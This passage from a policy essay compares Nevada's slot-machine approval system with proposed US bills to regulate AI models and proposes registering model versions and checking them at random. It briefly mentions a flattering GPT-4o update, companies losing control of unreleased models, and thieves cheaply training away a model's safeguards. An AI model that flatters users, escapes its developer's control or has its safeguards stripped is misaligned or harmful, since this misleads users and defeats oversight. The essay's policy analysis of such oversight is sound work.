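| Forbid release before approval | Yes | No | No |
| Obtain source code or weights | From every applicant | During an evaluation | Only if the company agrees |
| Enter premises | Yes | Not in its rules on general-purpose models | No specific power |
| Charge the applicant | Yes | No | No |
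| Discipline individuals | Yes | No, only companies | No specific power |
| Stop use | Yes, even during an appeal | Can require withdrawal because of a serious risk | No specific power |
| Check that the version in use is the tested one | Routinely | No routine check | No routine check |

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government more of these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

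Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles Nevada's system. It would require advanced models to be approved before release, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that companies may find the administration's voluntary testing hard to refuse. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

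The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test a model before it is released or even used internally. Gambling law has no equivalent of testing before internal use because a rigged slot machine takes nobody's money until a casino installs it, whereas an AI model can do damage from inside the company building it. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately.

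Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to advanced AI models before release but no power to block them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers would have to enter each model in a public registry before release. They would also have to give the NSA the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it at least 21 days beforehand. The NSA could offer guidance but could not require a fix. A developer that refused access would risk a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

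Those files would cover much of the manifest an inspector needs. But King & Spalding mentions no later check that the developer is serving the same files to customers. A Republican objection has since blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### The case for prior approval

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI has more recently supported mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An audit requirement is weaker than a licence unless someone has the power to act on a bad result.

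In September 2026 a group of organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that under voluntary transparency companies disclose only what they choose to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants regulation combined with legal liability, because the public bears the consequences of the race between developers.

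Two features of Nevada's system would help with AI models. Every approved version has a hash and a date, so an investigator can work out whether the software in use on a given day had approval. After Grok's prompt changed in May 2025, the public had to rely on xAI's account of when and how it changed. The regulator can also withdraw an approval without waiting for the company to agree that something is wrong. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, it did so voluntarily.

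Personal liability may matter most. Duball describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff worries about its models' security for months before a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The breach has led to a class action against OpenAI. If an executive had to certify the state of a model under penalty of perjury, as gaming machine manufacturers do in Nevada, the executive would find it much harder to ignore a written warning from staff.

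### The case against

A gaming laboratory can compare a game's calculated payback with a legal minimum, but no such figure exists for the safety of an AI model. A regulator could set limits on particular dangers, such as how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but experts would disagree about the tests and the limits. Gambling regulators also make some judgments without a number, as Nevada did with Universal's near-misses. Such disputes are exceptions in gambling, but a regulator of AI models would face one with almost every application.

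President Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Complexity makes approval less reliable, but it also weakens the case for relying on the companies, whose staff have to understand the same models.

Frequent changes are a more practical difficulty. If a company changed its service once a day and each change needed 21 days' notice, it would always have 21 changes waiting, some of them fixes for faults still affecting customers. The regulator could exempt small changes, but somebody would have to decide which were small. Regular retesting has the same problem. Desai praises a new certification that retests AI agents every quarter, but a service that changed daily would go through about 90 versions between tests.

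David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects to delay more generally. He called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). That doesn't establish which regulation is unnecessary, but a month's delay would cost an AI company far more than it costs a slot machine manufacturer. The rules may also become outdated. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had helped make the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete.

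Qualified testers are also scarce. Desai argues that an assessment needs both experts on how models behave and people trained to audit a company's controls, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. Nevada could not afford enough engineers to test slot machines, and AI companies pay far more than slot machine makers do. Fees from applicants could cover the salaries, but it would still take time for enough people to gain the right experience.

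Every copy of the weights that leaves the company is another copy that could be stolen. A manufacturer can replace a slot machine game if its code leaks, but nobody can recall leaked weights, and a thief can cheaply train away the model's safeguards. The SAFE AI Act would send the evaluators to the model, while Warner's bill would give the NSA access to the weights in what the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) calls a "secure testing environment". Sending the evaluators seems safer, but it makes them depend more on the company for their equipment. Neither approach helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because withdrawing approval would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

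Approval could also leave only a few firms doing the work, as it has with gaming machines, because few could keep up with the models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of AI developers. These reports would reveal any loss of independence but would not increase the number of auditors.

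AI development could become concentrated in fewer companies too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection to licensing in 2023, and Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford expensive assessments. One reply is to regulate only the largest companies heavily. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill set requirements according to the developer's size.

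Together, these objections make a strong case against approving every change in advance. They are weaker against approving a much more capable model once, before its first release, because such releases happen a few times a year and carry the greatest possible harm. They have little force against checking which version a company is running, because that requires no agreement on how safe a model has to be.

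### Registering versions and checking them at random

A smaller scheme could leave the decision to release a model with the developer and make sure only that the public and the regulator know what it has released. It might work like this:

1. Before serving a new version, the developer registers the hash of its manifest, the date, and the evaluations it has done. A named executive signs the entry.
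2. The developer can start serving the version immediately. For an urgent fix, it can register the change within 24 hours afterwards.
3. If the developer has not repeated an evaluation since the last version, the entry must state this and list what has changed.
4. An auditor sends requests at random times through ordinary customer accounts, and later picks some of the answers to check against the registered version.
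5. If they don't match, the developer has a few days to explain. The regulator then publishes the finding and can impose a fine.

The public register would list the version, date and evaluations. The prompts and other secrets would stay in a sealed deposit that the regulator could open after an incident.

Under this scheme, developers could register a badly tested model and serve it legally. They could also register hundreds of small changes based on one old evaluation. The third step would at least make this visible, and a customer such as a hospital could refuse to use a version that differed too much from the tested one.

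The law would have to forbid companies from serving an unregistered version and make it an offence to sign a false entry. Auditors would need permission to test without identifying themselves, even if the company's terms of service prohibit it. They would also need to run the registered weights on the company's premises or in protected hardware, see records of which server handled a request, and enter data centres without notice. The regulator should assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the developers, so that no auditor depends on pleasing a client. Warner's registry would be a starting point. In Europe, the AI Office could probably run such checks on a model it was already investigating, but random checks on every provider would need a clearer legal basis.

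The staff could be fairly small, perhaps 20 people. Suppose six companies each offer ten services, and the auditor checks 300 answers from each service every month, which should usually be enough to expose substitution in just 1% of answers. Computers would do nearly all of the 18,000 monthly checks. If one check in 1,000 raised a false alarm, and each alarm took two days to investigate, this would occupy about two people. Sending two inspectors to each of 50 data centres for three days, twice a year, would take 600 working days, or about three people. The rest of the staff would be engineers to maintain the tests, security staff and lawyers. By comparison, Ontario had 32 officers at its casinos for slot machines alone in 2010.

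The six companies in the White House accord could start without a law by including registration in the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 and asking their new auditors to run the checks. But a company could limit what its auditor saw or drop the arrangement after an embarrassing result, so a voluntary version would mainly test whether the method works.
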